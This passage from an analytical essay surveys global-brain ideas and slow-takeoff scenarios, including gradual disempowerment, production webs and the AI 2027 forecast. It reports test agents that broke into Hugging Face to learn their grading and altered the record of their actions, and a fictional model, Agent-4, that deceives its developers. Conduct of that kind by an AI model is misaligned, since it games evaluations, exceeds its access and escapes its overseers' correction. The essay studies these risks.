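The incident surprised even one of the investigators, who wrote about it in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But people who read the records easily understood the agents' aim, which was much like that of students who try to find out how an examiner marks papers. Most of the difficulty was in noticing that there was something to read. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

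The investigators also had much of the agents' reasoning, which the agents had written down before they acted. The agents made little effort to disguise it, even when they were altering the record of their actions. Nobody studying a firm or a market has this advantage, because employees and traders leave emails and accounts but seldom a running record of why they did each thing.

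## The global brain: people as parts of a worldwide network

A global brain is a worldwide network of people, software and devices regarded as one information-processing system. Unlike the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face, which contained only programs, it would include people. Writers have imagined such a network for more than a century, and most looked forward to it. Schneider thinks one may be forming now, and that it could develop goals its owners neither chose nor understand.

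### From a world encyclopaedia to a network that wakes up

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism whose parts depend on one another more and more as it grows. As Heylighen explains in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2012), Spencer thought the comparison failed for the brain. Consciousness in a society is spread among its members rather than concentrated in one part, as it is in an animal's body, so Spencer found no organ that thinks for the whole.

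In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and everybody could use. He hoped it would give people a common purpose and lead to world peace. It would have stored shared knowledge but had no power to act. The French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin went further and expected a network of thought around the planet that would unite people in a kind of super-consciousness.

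Other writers imagined people losing their independence. Thomas Moynihan, in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, describes a 1912 novel by Gaston de Pawlowski in which worldwide exchange gradually produces a huge organism whose cells are people. The organism is not conscious, and nobody notices that people have come to serve the machines they built to serve them. In Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930), a mechanical brain in the Sahara comes to do all the world's thinking, which Britton thought was good. The philosopher Bertrand Russell admired Britton but pointed out that a brain rules its body as an autocrat, and asked whether there was any reason to suppose that hair and nails like being cut.

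The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought computers into the idea. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. One was that large computer networks and their users might "wake up". Vinge thought that every improvement in how people find and share information makes them slightly more intelligent, though the developers usually don't see it that way. He also thought that the internet might produce superhuman intelligence before any other project did, and that the final step could surprise even the researchers who caused it. He was not hopeful about the result, and his metaphor of waking up leaves open what goals such a network would have.

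### Heylighen's superorganism

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) tries to replace the metaphors with a mechanism. He compares mines and oil wells to a mouth, roads to blood vessels, and the police and courts to an immune system. He cares whether treating society as an organism makes sense of how it is changing, much as Dennett cares whether the intentional stance predicts what a thing will do. He doesn't insist that society is literally an organism.

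Organisms hold certain quantities steady. The human body, for example, stays at about 36.5 degrees by sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold. Heylighen takes his account of this from the control theorist William Powers. The organism senses how far a quantity has moved from its preferred value, acts to reduce the difference, then senses the quantity again. Small differences must trigger large actions, which Powers calls amplification. If the actions are too weak, the outcome depends as much on the disturbance as on the organism.

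Heylighen thinks the market contains a loop of this kind, much like the self-correction in Hayek's tin market but with amplification added. The price serves as the sensor, and producers act on it. The loop's goal is to satisfy the combined demand of all consumers. The market therefore controls the supply of tin, although no person or group controls the market.

Heylighen infers the amplification from how prices work rather than measuring it. He also accepts that markets produce speculative bubbles and pollution, and that a government has to correct these from outside.

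In Heylighen's model, the internet is the superorganism's developing brain. He proposed that links between web pages should strengthen when many people read one page soon after another, and fade when they don't, as connections do between brain cells that fire in succession. A search could then spread along the strongest links. In a small prototype he built with a colleague, the words "building", "work" and "paper" led to "office". Each reader only wants the next page, but their combined choices determine which ideas the network links, and those links change what they read next. The readers are parts of a system that learns associations, though it doesn't learn a goal in this way.

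Heylighen considers the integration of people into this network both desirable and inescapable. He expects it to increase their freedom, because a very complex system works best when its parts make their own decisions. His optimism comes partly from the model, in which the system's goal is to give people what they want. A system with that goal can't easily turn against them, though demand gives more weight to the wants of people with more money.

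### Schneider's four premises

Schneider calls the older accounts utopian because their authors did not foresee misaligned AI, cyberattacks or social media bubbles. Her own argument, which she finished in January 2025, has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, a worldwide adaptive system that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
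3. People become two-way nodes in this system by connecting to it.
4. If the first three premises hold, these people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who connect in this way become part of a global brain.

The first premise is weaker than it sounds, because Schneider counts a system as hyperintelligent if it either surpasses people in every way or is a "savant", far better than people at some things and seriously deficient at others. Language models qualify as savants because they can write ten pages in seconds but also invent facts, so she holds that the first premise is already true.

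The second premise requires a complex adaptive system, such as an economy, whose parts keep adjusting to each other and to their surroundings without complete central direction. A global brain must also draw on much of the internet's content and have many of the human brain's abilities, such as attention and memory. Schneider's example is a future Google whose search, email, maps and other services have merged into a single, more intelligent system. She leaves this premise open because a network's abilities can be hard to see from outside, and governments may have secret systems that draw on public ones. But if current trends continue, she expects the premise to become true within five to ten years, by 2035 at the latest.

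A node is anything that supplies the network with information or does some of its processing. A humidity sensor only sends information, while a two-way node also receives it. Brain implants would make people two-way nodes, but a phone is enough. For example, a social media platform uses what someone watches to choose her next video, and her reaction to that video affects the choice after it. Schneider considers the third premise true now. Read strictly, it can't be true before the second, because nobody can be a node in a global brain that doesn't exist. The weaker claim that people now exchange feedback with AI services is hard to dispute.

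The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, since Schneider defines a global brain as including its nodes, so her argument depends mostly on the second premise. Even if the second premise is true, it doesn't follow that the network has goals of its own, because her definition covers two very different kinds of global brain.

### Who controls a global brain

A "leashed in" global brain is one that an organisation controls. An autonomous one makes decisions, sets goals and acts on them, and its owners may be unable to predict or understand it. Schneider uses "autonomy" to mean only independent action, and does not claim that the system would have beliefs or desires. She thinks one system could combine both kinds, or start out leashed in and become autonomous.

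A government might connect cameras, phones and chatbots to watch its population. The people in this network could be badly off and know nothing about it, but the officials who ran it would understand its goal, because the goal would be theirs. Only an autonomous global brain could have a goal that no person understood.

Schneider thinks an autonomous system could arise from what she and Kyle Kilian call the megasystem control problem, in which the AI services of rival companies interact and nobody owns or tests the combination. The usual worry about AI control is that a single machine will outwit its makers. A company can change its own chatbot if it misbehaves, but no company or government has authority over the combined system. Schneider compares testing each service separately to trying to explain a flock by studying one bird.

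Schneider's evidence that interacting AI systems behave unexpectedly includes a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, in which teams of AI players learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. The players found new ways to reach a goal that programmers had set, so in Hammond and colleagues' terms this is an emergent capability, not an emergent goal. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer example, because the agents' cooperation extended outside the test. But one company owned all the agents and had the authority to stop them. The problem Schneider describes would be harder to solve, because many companies would have to agree to act.

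She also argues that people may not know the nature of the larger system they belong to, or even how many such systems there are. She calls this "system externalism". It is plausible, and true of much simpler systems. Few people who pay by card, for example, know how banks settle the payment. But people who don't know these things may still be able to find out.

Schneider compares people to ants that have no conception of their colony, but she accepts that people, unlike ants, can form theories about the systems they belong to. Groups of people know a good deal about macroeconomics, for example, even though no one person fully understands it. By that comparison, a global brain would be at the third grade of not understanding, where members can grasp the goal only as a group of specialists. She expects a global brain to be harder to understand than an economy, because people would first have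 to recognise it as a form of collective behaviour, and they have no theory of how it evolves.

She points out that these networks are shaped by market forces, the cost and speed of computing, and regulation, rather than by Darwinian evolution. Market forces might keep a network working towards a goal, as natural selection does for an ant colony, because services that keep their users survive and others close. But that goal would probably be to keep users or make money, and people understand both.

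### Whether a goal could be beyond any human grasp

A stronger claim is that the network's goal could be at the fourth grade, where members can't grasp it even with help. To support taking this seriously, Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. If people stood to a network as dogs stand to people, more time and more researchers wouldn't help. The comparison illustrates such a position but doesn't show that people are in it.

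In his psychology book *The Sensory Order*, Hayek treats the mind as an apparatus that sorts events into classes, and argues that such an apparatus must be more complex than the things it sorts. Suppose a machine sorts parcels by five yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are heavy or fragile. Five answers describe any one parcel, but the machine needs 2⁵ = 32 separate responses to treat every kind of parcel differently. With ten properties, it needs 1,024. To fully sort things as complex as itself, a machine would have to be more complex than it is. Hayek concludes that the mind can never fully explain itself. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), scholars commonly take Hayek's book to show that people can explain only the principle behind complex phenomena.

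A global brain would include the people trying to explain it, along with their computers. If Hayek is right, they could never fully explain it. But they wouldn't need a full explanation to know its goal, because a goal can have a short description even when the mechanism does not. For example, nobody can trace every chemical reaction that keeps a body warm, but the temperature those reactions maintain is a single number.

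This answer fails if the goal has no short description. Heylighen's market seems to have one, to satisfy demand, but "demand" stands for what billions of people want, which changes every day. The one word is enough for people because they know what it is to want something. Suppose a network kept steady a weighted combination of ten thousand quantities, including prices, data traffic and hours of sleep, using weights it had learned from experience. If no simpler rule lay behind the weights, researchers could see every one and still not understand the network's goal as they understand a company's goal of making a profit.

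A short description is also useless to someone who lacks the concepts, as the sheepdog lacks the concept of a loan. Unlike the dog, people can invent concepts and teach them to one another, as economists did with inflation. A missing concept might delay understanding for decades without preventing it. Nobody can give an example of a concept that no human could ever learn, but we would expect that whether or not such concepts exist.

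A goal could also change before anyone had time to identify it, but people might still recognise a more stable goal behind the changes. In Heylighen's model, an organism constantly adjusts its lower goals to its circumstances, but they all serve its survival.

The collective goals that researchers have identified, such as a good nest or a high price, are all easy to state. This is weak evidence that a network's goals would also be easy to state, because researchers are most likely to find the goals they can describe.

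### What would show that the network has a goal

A sceptic could accept Schneider's account of connection and feedback and still deny that the network has a goal. When someone holds a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, feedback produces a howl, but the equipment has no goal. The flash crash also involved a lot of feedback. A complex adaptive system need not have a goal. Schneider makes goals an extra requirement for an autonomous global brain, but gives no test for detecting them.

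Powers's idea of amplification suggests one measurement. In the simplest control loop, the corrective action is *G* times the deviation that remains. If *d* is the disturbance and *e* is the remaining deviation, then *e* = *d* − *Ge*, which gives:

*e* = *d* / (1 + *G*)

The whole disturbance remains when *G* = 0, half remains when *G* = 1, and 5 per cent remains when *G* = 19. Suppose regulators ban videos that play automatically, and this at first cuts the time people spend on a group of linked apps by 20 minutes a day. If usage recovers to one minute below its old level, the network has undone 95 per cent of the change. If it stays ten minutes below, the network has undone half, and the ban and the network have influenced the result equally.

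Strong resistance alone would not show that the network is pursuing a goal, because a stiff spring also resists being stretched. The regulators would also need to name in advance the quantity they expect the network to restore, and then run the blocked-route test. For example, if more frequent notifications had brought users back, the regulators would restrict those notifications too and see whether usage recovered again.

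The regulators would also have to rule out that someone was directing the network. If managers at one company had ordered each change, the goal would be the company's, and the managers could explain it. A recovery across the services of several rival companies would be more interesting, but each company might just be trying to win back its own users. The regulators could apply Jørgensen and colleagues' test, which is whether treating the group as a single agent predicts what it will do, and compare that prediction with one that treats each company separately. Strong evidence for a network goal would be one company's service regularly giving up users so that another's could keep them, without any agreement between the companies or benefit to the first.

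Testing for a goal that nobody can describe is harder, because the regulators couldn't name it in advance. They could instead train a program on past disturbances and have it predict which new ones the network would undo. If the program predicted well, and every short description of a goal that people proposed did much worse, this would be better evidence of a goal beyond human grasp than a series of failed policies. It wouldn't be proof, because somebody might later find a good short description.

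## How gradual emergence compares with other slow-takeoff scenarios

Schneider's autonomous global brain would develop over several years from services that already exist. Other writers have also described people losing control of the future slowly, without a single machine seizing power. In most of their scenarios, people can usually understand what the companies and governments around them are pursuing, but they can no longer change it.

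### Two definitions of slow takeoff

Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to the research group AI Impacts, his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. He would therefore call a five-year transition moderate, although many people now call it slow.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff by economic growth instead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the criterion is that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

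If output doubles in *T* years at a constant rate, the annual growth rate is:

*g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1

| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | about 3% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff does not require constant growth. Suppose world output has been growing slowly, then grows by 10, 15, 20 and 32 per cent in four successive years. Since 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.20 × 1.32 is about 2, output has doubled, and if it doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows by 3 per cent a year for three years, by 30 per cent in the fourth and by 100 per cent in the fifth, it has risen by only 42 per cent when the one-year doubling starts, so the takeoff is fast.

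Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be sudden by historical standards, because the world economy normally grows by a few per cent a year. He thinks AI that can produce 50 per cent annual growth will probably arrive years before AI that can produce 100 per cent, because very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI.

The two definitions can classify the same scenario differently. If AI took over most decisions during the next century while the economy grew by 4 per cent a year, this would be a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition. Christiano's would not apply, because output would never double in a year.

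Economic growth is also an imperfect guide to who has control. A new technology can reduce measured output at first, while companies reorganise around it. People might lose the ability to change course well before growth speeds up, or long afterwards.

### Companies that stop needing people

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an economy that no longer serves anybody. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company seeks profit, but its profit depends on people who want other things. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customers want to drive their children to sports practice.

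The company then replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a program that designs batteries, and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each change raises profits. Later, banks run by software own the company, and it sells its batteries to trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happens everywhere, the economy can keep building mines, factories and robots with no people in it.

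In Heylighen's model, the market has the reassuring goal of satisfying demand. Alexander's scenario shows that the demand need not come from people. A mine might buy robots from a factory that buys the mine's iron, and prices would balance supply and demand between them as well as they do in the tin market.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a more detailed account in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He calls the group of automated companies a production web. It develops as follows:

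1. Technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it run their staff directly.
2. Companies that use the software heavily outperform the rest, so the others have to adopt it.
3. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another. Between them they can make almost everything they need.
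4. Software and robots replace most of the remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. The companies switch to digital currencies because human banks are too slow. Regulators lose the payment records they used for audits.
6. People get cheap goods, so they have trouble proving in court that the companies are harming them.
7. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with their own survival, the companies' facilities are too well defended, and too necessary for daily life, to shut down.

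The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch describes each company's objective as a loose mixture of profit, size, market share and status that its software learned by imitating human managers. The software stores this objective as a huge set of numbers, so nobody can determine it exactly, but people can still describe it well enough to see what the companies are doing.

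He calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning it leads to much the same result whichever agents carry it out. If one company refused to automate, a competitor would take its customers.

The production web arguably has a system-level goal. If one country stopped companies from replacing their managers and production moved abroad, automation would continue despite the rule. But this argument depends on companies being able to move to a country without the rule. If every large economy enforced it, companies might comply, which would suggest that they had been taking the easiest option all along and that the web had no goal of its own.

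### Targets that are easy to measure

Christiano's own scenario also needs no sudden takeover. *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the observation that trial and error works best for goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help worked.

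People therefore give AI systems a measurable stand-in for what they want. A police force might ask its system to reduce reported crime, and a company might ask its system to increase profit. At first, improving these measures also improves what people care about. But as the systems get better at improving the measures, they find easier ways to do it. Reported crime also falls if victims stop reporting, and profit also rises if the company manipulates its customers or captures its regulator.

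For a while, people notice such problems and correct the measures. The police force might switch from counting reported crimes to surveying victims. But the corrections become too complicated for people to devise, so they use AI for this, and that AI also needs a measurable target. Christiano argues that millions of systems pursuing simple targets would eventually combine to oppose any large reform that threatened those targets.

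In this scenario, nobody builds a machine whose goal is to rule the world. In the second part of the essay, Christiano separately considers AI systems that seek influence for themselves and might suddenly stop cooperating with people.

The first part comes closer than Alexander's or Critch's scenario to a goal humans cannot understand. Anyone can understand a target such as fewer reported crimes, but the combined direction of a million systems with different targets might have no short description, as with the weighted combination of ten thousand quantities. Although Christiano calls the system incomprehensible, his conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the systems inside it would still resist reform even if someone published a perfect explanation of the whole.

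He gives no date at which people lose control, and thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong. A country that tried to slow the process down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

### Institutions that serve people because they need them

In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain why companies and governments currently serve people as well as they do. They call the loss of this arrangement "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover.

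The argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, currently produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They make deliberate choices, for example by voting and shopping, and the systems also depend on their work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
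4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and the new law can make it wealthier.
6. If several systems drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

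The second claim is the most original. A government needs its people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. If it treats them badly enough, it may lose revenue or its soldiers may refuse orders. This gives it a reason to look after people who have never voted. A government that collected its revenue from automated companies and defended itself with machines would have less reason to do so.

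States funded by oil revenue offer a partial preview, because they can pay for much of what they do without taxing their people's work. Some are notably unresponsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. These cases support the view that dependence on people's work helps keep governments aligned, but suggest that good institutions can survive without that dependence, at least while people still staff them.

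Culture may follow a similar course. People now write most of the stories and arguments that other people take seriously, so an idea that destroyed its followers would soon have no one left to spread it. If AI systems produced most of this material and also read and responded to it, an idea could spread widely even if it harmed people. Culture also shapes what customers and voters ask for, so they might use their remaining choices to speed up the change.

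Gradual emergence does not require any AI to disobey anyone. The software an accountant uses and the software that replaces her may both do exactly what they are told. The aims belong to the company, which seeks growth, and to the state, which seeks revenue and security. Axelrod and Hillis listed these among the aims of organisations run by people.

It is less clear that gradual disempowerment as a whole is the goal of any person or system. In much of it, each organisation takes whichever step is cheapest, and these steps all reduce human influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a goal, because an unintended loss of influence is just as dangerous if nobody can stop it.

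### Collapse and patchwork

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slow route to catastrophe that involves no common goal. She distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity's future, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the harms in her scenario as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. He also objects that people would resist more than such scenarios assume.

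The harms make one another worse. Suppose years of faked recordings have taught people to distrust official announcements. A cyberattack then cuts off the power in several cities, and many people take the government's broadcast instructions for another fake. A blackout that the country could once have managed turns into panic. No system was trying to cause the panic, and if somebody had removed the fake recordings, no system would have worked to restore the distrust.

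Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask instead where powerful AI will first appear. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people, may first exist as a "patchwork AGI", a network of less capable agents.

A client might ask an agent for a report on a company's finances. If the agent is good at planning but bad at reading accounts, it could pay another agent to extract the figures and a third to analyse them. None of the three could write the report alone. As more specialised agents join and learn to find one another, the network can take on more kinds of work, until it has general abilities that no member has. Tomašev and colleagues think such a network could be cheaper than using one very capable model for everything.

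Testing each agent before release would not detect the emergence of such a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had combined abilities of this kind on a small scale. Tomašev and colleagues propose confining agents to controlled markets in which supervisors can check transactions, track each agent's reputation and intervene. Their hypothesis is mainly about an emergent capability. The network might work only on goals that its users had chosen, and some further process would be needed for it to develop a goal of its own.

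### A takeoff led by identifiable AI systems

Many forecasters expect particular AI systems, built by particular companies, to lead the transition. The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Alexander co-wrote the scenario.

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By early 2027 its agents can program better than people, and by the end of the year the company has AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Researchers find evidence that one model, Agent-4, has been deceiving them and aims to design a successor loyal to itself. In one ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, whose successors eventually kill nearly everybody. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can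 read.

Bostrom would call this scenario a moderate takeoff because its main steps take months, but Christiano would call it fast because superhuman AI arrives before the economy has had four years to double. A takeoff led by identifiable systems could also be slower if each improvement in AI research took longer.

The pace remains a central question in the group's forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it grows six- to eightfold each year.

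In September 2026, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates the research that produces better AI. Their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, according to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

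In a takeoff of this kind, people would know which system to examine and which company could switch it off. They might still misunderstand its goals, since Agent-4 deceives its developers, but they would have only one model's goals to work out. In a production web, regulators could examine every model and find each working as intended without finding the cause of the problem.

The two paths can also combine. If a government already relied on AI for most of its decisions, a single misaligned system would have to get past fewer people to take over. A researcher who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment has said that he studies the subject in large part because of this increased risk of a takeover.

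### Goals people cannot understand and goals they cannot change

The table compares the scenarios with Schneider's global brain.

| Scenario | What holds the goal | Could anyone state it? | Must any single AI be misaligned? | Pace | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascended economy | Companies that trade with one another | Yes: profit and growth | No | One replacement at a time; no dates | When the economy no longer needs human workers, owners or customers |
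| Easily measured targets | Millions of AI systems | Each target, yes; their combined direction, perhaps not | Slightly, since each pursues a stand-in for what people want | Gradual; no dates | No clear moment |
| Production web | Automated companies | Roughly: profit, size, market share and status | Slightly, since their objectives leave out some human needs | Years | When people depend on the companies and cannot shut them down |
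| Gradual disempowerment | Companies and states, with culture changing alongside them | Yes, for each organisation | No | Gradual; no dates | When people lack the resources or influence to reverse it |
| Accumulative risk | No common goal | Does not apply | No | Slow damage, then rapid collapse | When a shock hits institutions too weak to absorb it |
| Patchwork AGI | Users, or possibly the network | Usually, if users set the tasks | No | Depends on how quickly agents connect | None given |
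| Autonomous global brain | The network | Perhaps not | No | A global brain by 2035 on current trends; no date for autonomy | None given |
| *AI 2027*, first ending | One company's AI | Roughly, once somebody uncovers it | Yes | A few years, with the main steps taking months | When a misaligned AI designs its successor |

Only the autonomous global brain scenario centers on a goal that people may not understand, and Schneider says only that the brain's owners may fail to understand that goal. Christiano's scenario allows for such a goal but does not depend on one. The scenarios described by Alexander, by Critch, and by Kulveit and colleagues require only goals that people cannot change.

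Critch's scenario shows most clearly that people can understand a system without being able to control it. His regulators are at the second grade of not understanding when the payment records disappear, because they would have learned from the records what the companies were doing. Later everybody understands well enough, but by then understanding no longer helps them regain control.

The distinction affects what people should do. If the main danger were an incomprehensible goal, the most useful work would be on ways to detect and explain it. If the main danger were a goal that people understand but cannot change, they would need to keep the powers they now have, such as the right to close a company or cut its funding, and use them while the economy still depends on human work. Explaining the goal after those powers had gone would be much less useful.

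Scenarios that rely only on familiar goals also require fewer assumptions. Companies already seek profit and states already seek revenue, so nobody has to show that a new kind of goal will emerge. But anyone proposing such a scenario has to explain why people who can see what is happening, and would be harmed by it, would let it continue.

### Whether loyal AIs would prevent it

Suppose everyone has a loyal AI adviser that is as capable as any other AI. Before a board lets software run its company, each director asks her adviser whether the board could still take back control in ten years. If the adviser expects that it couldn't, she votes against the plan. Her own power is at stake, so she has reason to do this even if she doesn't care about humanity.

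Critics raised this objection soon after Kulveit and colleagues published their work, and one co-author acknowledged that they had not directly addressed it. Christiano had already used a similar argument against Critch. He suggested that if the AI running each company were truly loyal to its shareholders, the AIs would recognise that things were going badly for people and coordinate to prevent it.

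Advisers could also invest money, negotiate contracts and look for allies on their users' behalf, so a person would not have to keep up with the economy herself. In another essay, Christiano considers what happens if people use this help less single-mindedly than an unaligned AI would. Suppose such an AI owns 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the long-term future, while people own 99 per cent and spend a tenth of it that way. The AI's share of the spending is then 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent, so people lose some influence but keep most of it.

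The first reply is that most AI will not be loyal to individuals, because the companies and governments that develop and use it will align it with their own interests. A citizen's AI adviser might tell her that the government is slipping out of human control, then refuse to help her do anything drastic because it must obey the law. The reply also casts doubt on how much control leaders have now. A prime minister often serves the institution she supposedly directs, because that is how she keeps her position.

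The second reply is about competition. One author imagines two teams of people and AIs. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that people stay in charge. If the more powerful team survives, it will probably be Team A, and its people will no longer be in charge.

A small difference in growth could be enough. Suppose Team A grows by 10 per cent a month, and Team B by 8 per cent because its people take time to read and discuss proposals. After five years, Team A is about three times as large as Team B ((1.10/1.08)⁶⁰ ≈ 3). Both teams' advisers may have been honest. Team A's people might have heard the warning and gone ahead because they expected Team B to do so if they didn't.

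However, this model assumes that the weaker team disappears. Companies often survive beside a rival three times their size, and states can make agreements or form alliances. The model also assumes that people who hand over decisions hand over the benefits too. People who hire a fund manager give up most decisions about their savings but still expect to receive the money. Critics of the scenario argue that even selfish shareholders would keep their right to the profits of a fully automated company, so those profits would still go to human beings.

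The authors doubt that such ownership would remain meaningful. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and a person who lives entirely on investments has no wages to fall back on if the state stops doing so. One author compares future owners with the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has little say over how much they collect or how they spend it. A critic replied that kings did not lose their power through a quiet administrative change. Parliament fought and beheaded Charles I, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what could happen to them.

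A third difficulty is that people want incompatible things. Someone may want to know the truth about her company but not want to hear bad news about a plan she has publicly supported. An adviser can follow one of these wishes only by overriding the other. If it tells her the bad news anyway, it serves her better but has started to decide for her which of her wishes count.

A warning also does not solve a problem that needs many people to act together. Governments have had clear scientific advice about climate change for decades, and their joint response has been slow. Loyal advisers might help by finding agreements that people would never have thought of, but they could not make everyone accept those agreements, and a race continues if even half of the competitors refuse to join.

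Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, is more doubtful about the scenario. He thinks its convincing versions involve either misaligned AI or a small group of people gaining extreme power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that the remaining cases are about a tenth as likely as catastrophe from either of those causes. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances than deciding everything themselves would.

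The objection makes it seem unlikely that every human being would lose power while loyal AI was available. It is a much weaker reason to expect that people who own no shares and whose votes no longer matter would keep theirs. If a few hundred owners used loyal AI to stay in charge of the economy, most people would be disempowered, but the system would pursue its owners' goals, which the owners would understand.

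Loyal advisers would also change what people could understand. A question that now takes a roomful of specialists to answer might take only an hour's conversation with an adviser, which would move many people from the third grade of not understanding to the second or first. If a goal were beyond human grasp even with help, an adviser could not explain it, but might still predict what the system would do and tell its user which choices would leave her able to change her mind. She could act on this advice without understanding the goal.

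People would still need institutions capable of acting on the advice. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments could gradually lose this ability, though he doesn't discuss loyal advisers. In his account, AI systems select information for the attention it attracts, which leads governments to spend their time and money on visible crises. Experts who work on slower problems keep getting reassigned to emergencies, and many leave. With fewer people able to do the work, officials rely more on AI, until nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge its recommendations. The AI may also continue to follow values that people gave it decades earlier and have since revised.

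Sahoo turned these mechanisms into equations and simulated them. After 15 to 20 simulated years, human institutions could no longer recover. This took 25 to 35 years if people had formal ways to contest decisions and governments had to give some attention to important but less visible problems. The simulation shows that the mechanisms could reinforce one another. Its timings depend on its assumptions, so they are weak evidence about when, or whether, a real government would lose the ability to recover.

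His remedies sacrifice efficiency on purpose. Governments would protect the budgets of agencies that work on long-term problems, and require people to deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI could decide faster. They would also limit the use of economic power to buy political influence. A country that adopted these rules alone would be in Team B's position, so it would probably need its rivals to adopt them too.

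## Whether such a transition could pass unnoticed

People can only use their power to close a company or cut its funding if they realise in time that they need to. They might not notice that anything is changing, or they might notice many changes without seeing that these add up to a system with a goal. They might also recognise the system and its goal but not realise that they can no longer reverse the changes.

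The loan officer's bank could produce all three mistakes. People in the towns that lost credit would probably notice shops closing, but they might blame online shopping rather than the scoring software. An official who traced the closures to the software could order the bank to judge applications by hand again, but the last employees who knew how might already have retired. Evidence that people would notice the closures, their cause, or the loss of expertise is therefore weak evidence that they would notice the other two.

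### Looking for the wrong kind of machine

Hillis thinks that a level of organisation higher than the individual person is probably emerging already, and that people will find it very hard to perceive. He blames the idea of the golem, the clay figure in Jewish legend that its maker brings to life. He says people find the idea of a humanlike machine so compelling that they overlook organisations made of people and computers. He thinks humanlike machines are possible but doesn't expect them to come first. He grants that people see aspects of what is happening, but thinks few see the whole.

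Schneider has a similar worry about artificial general intelligence, if the term means a machine that matches human abilities. To match people exactly, "savants" such as language models would have to get worse at what they do best, and no company has a reason to do that. Someone who waited for an exact match before becoming concerned might wait forever, while the systems became far more capable than any person.

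Both arguments are about what people pay attention to, which can change. Since Hillis spoke in 2019, researchers have written a good deal about automated companies, networks of agents and the slow loss of human influence, so his claim has become less plausible about specialists. It may still hold for the general public, but neither he nor Schneider gives evidence of what most people expect.

### Where a network begins and ends

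Even someone looking for the right kind of system might be unable to tell which one they had found. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. Several AI networks can use the same app, and each may do something different with the app's data. The networks overlap, and some of their parts may belong to organisations that keep them secret.

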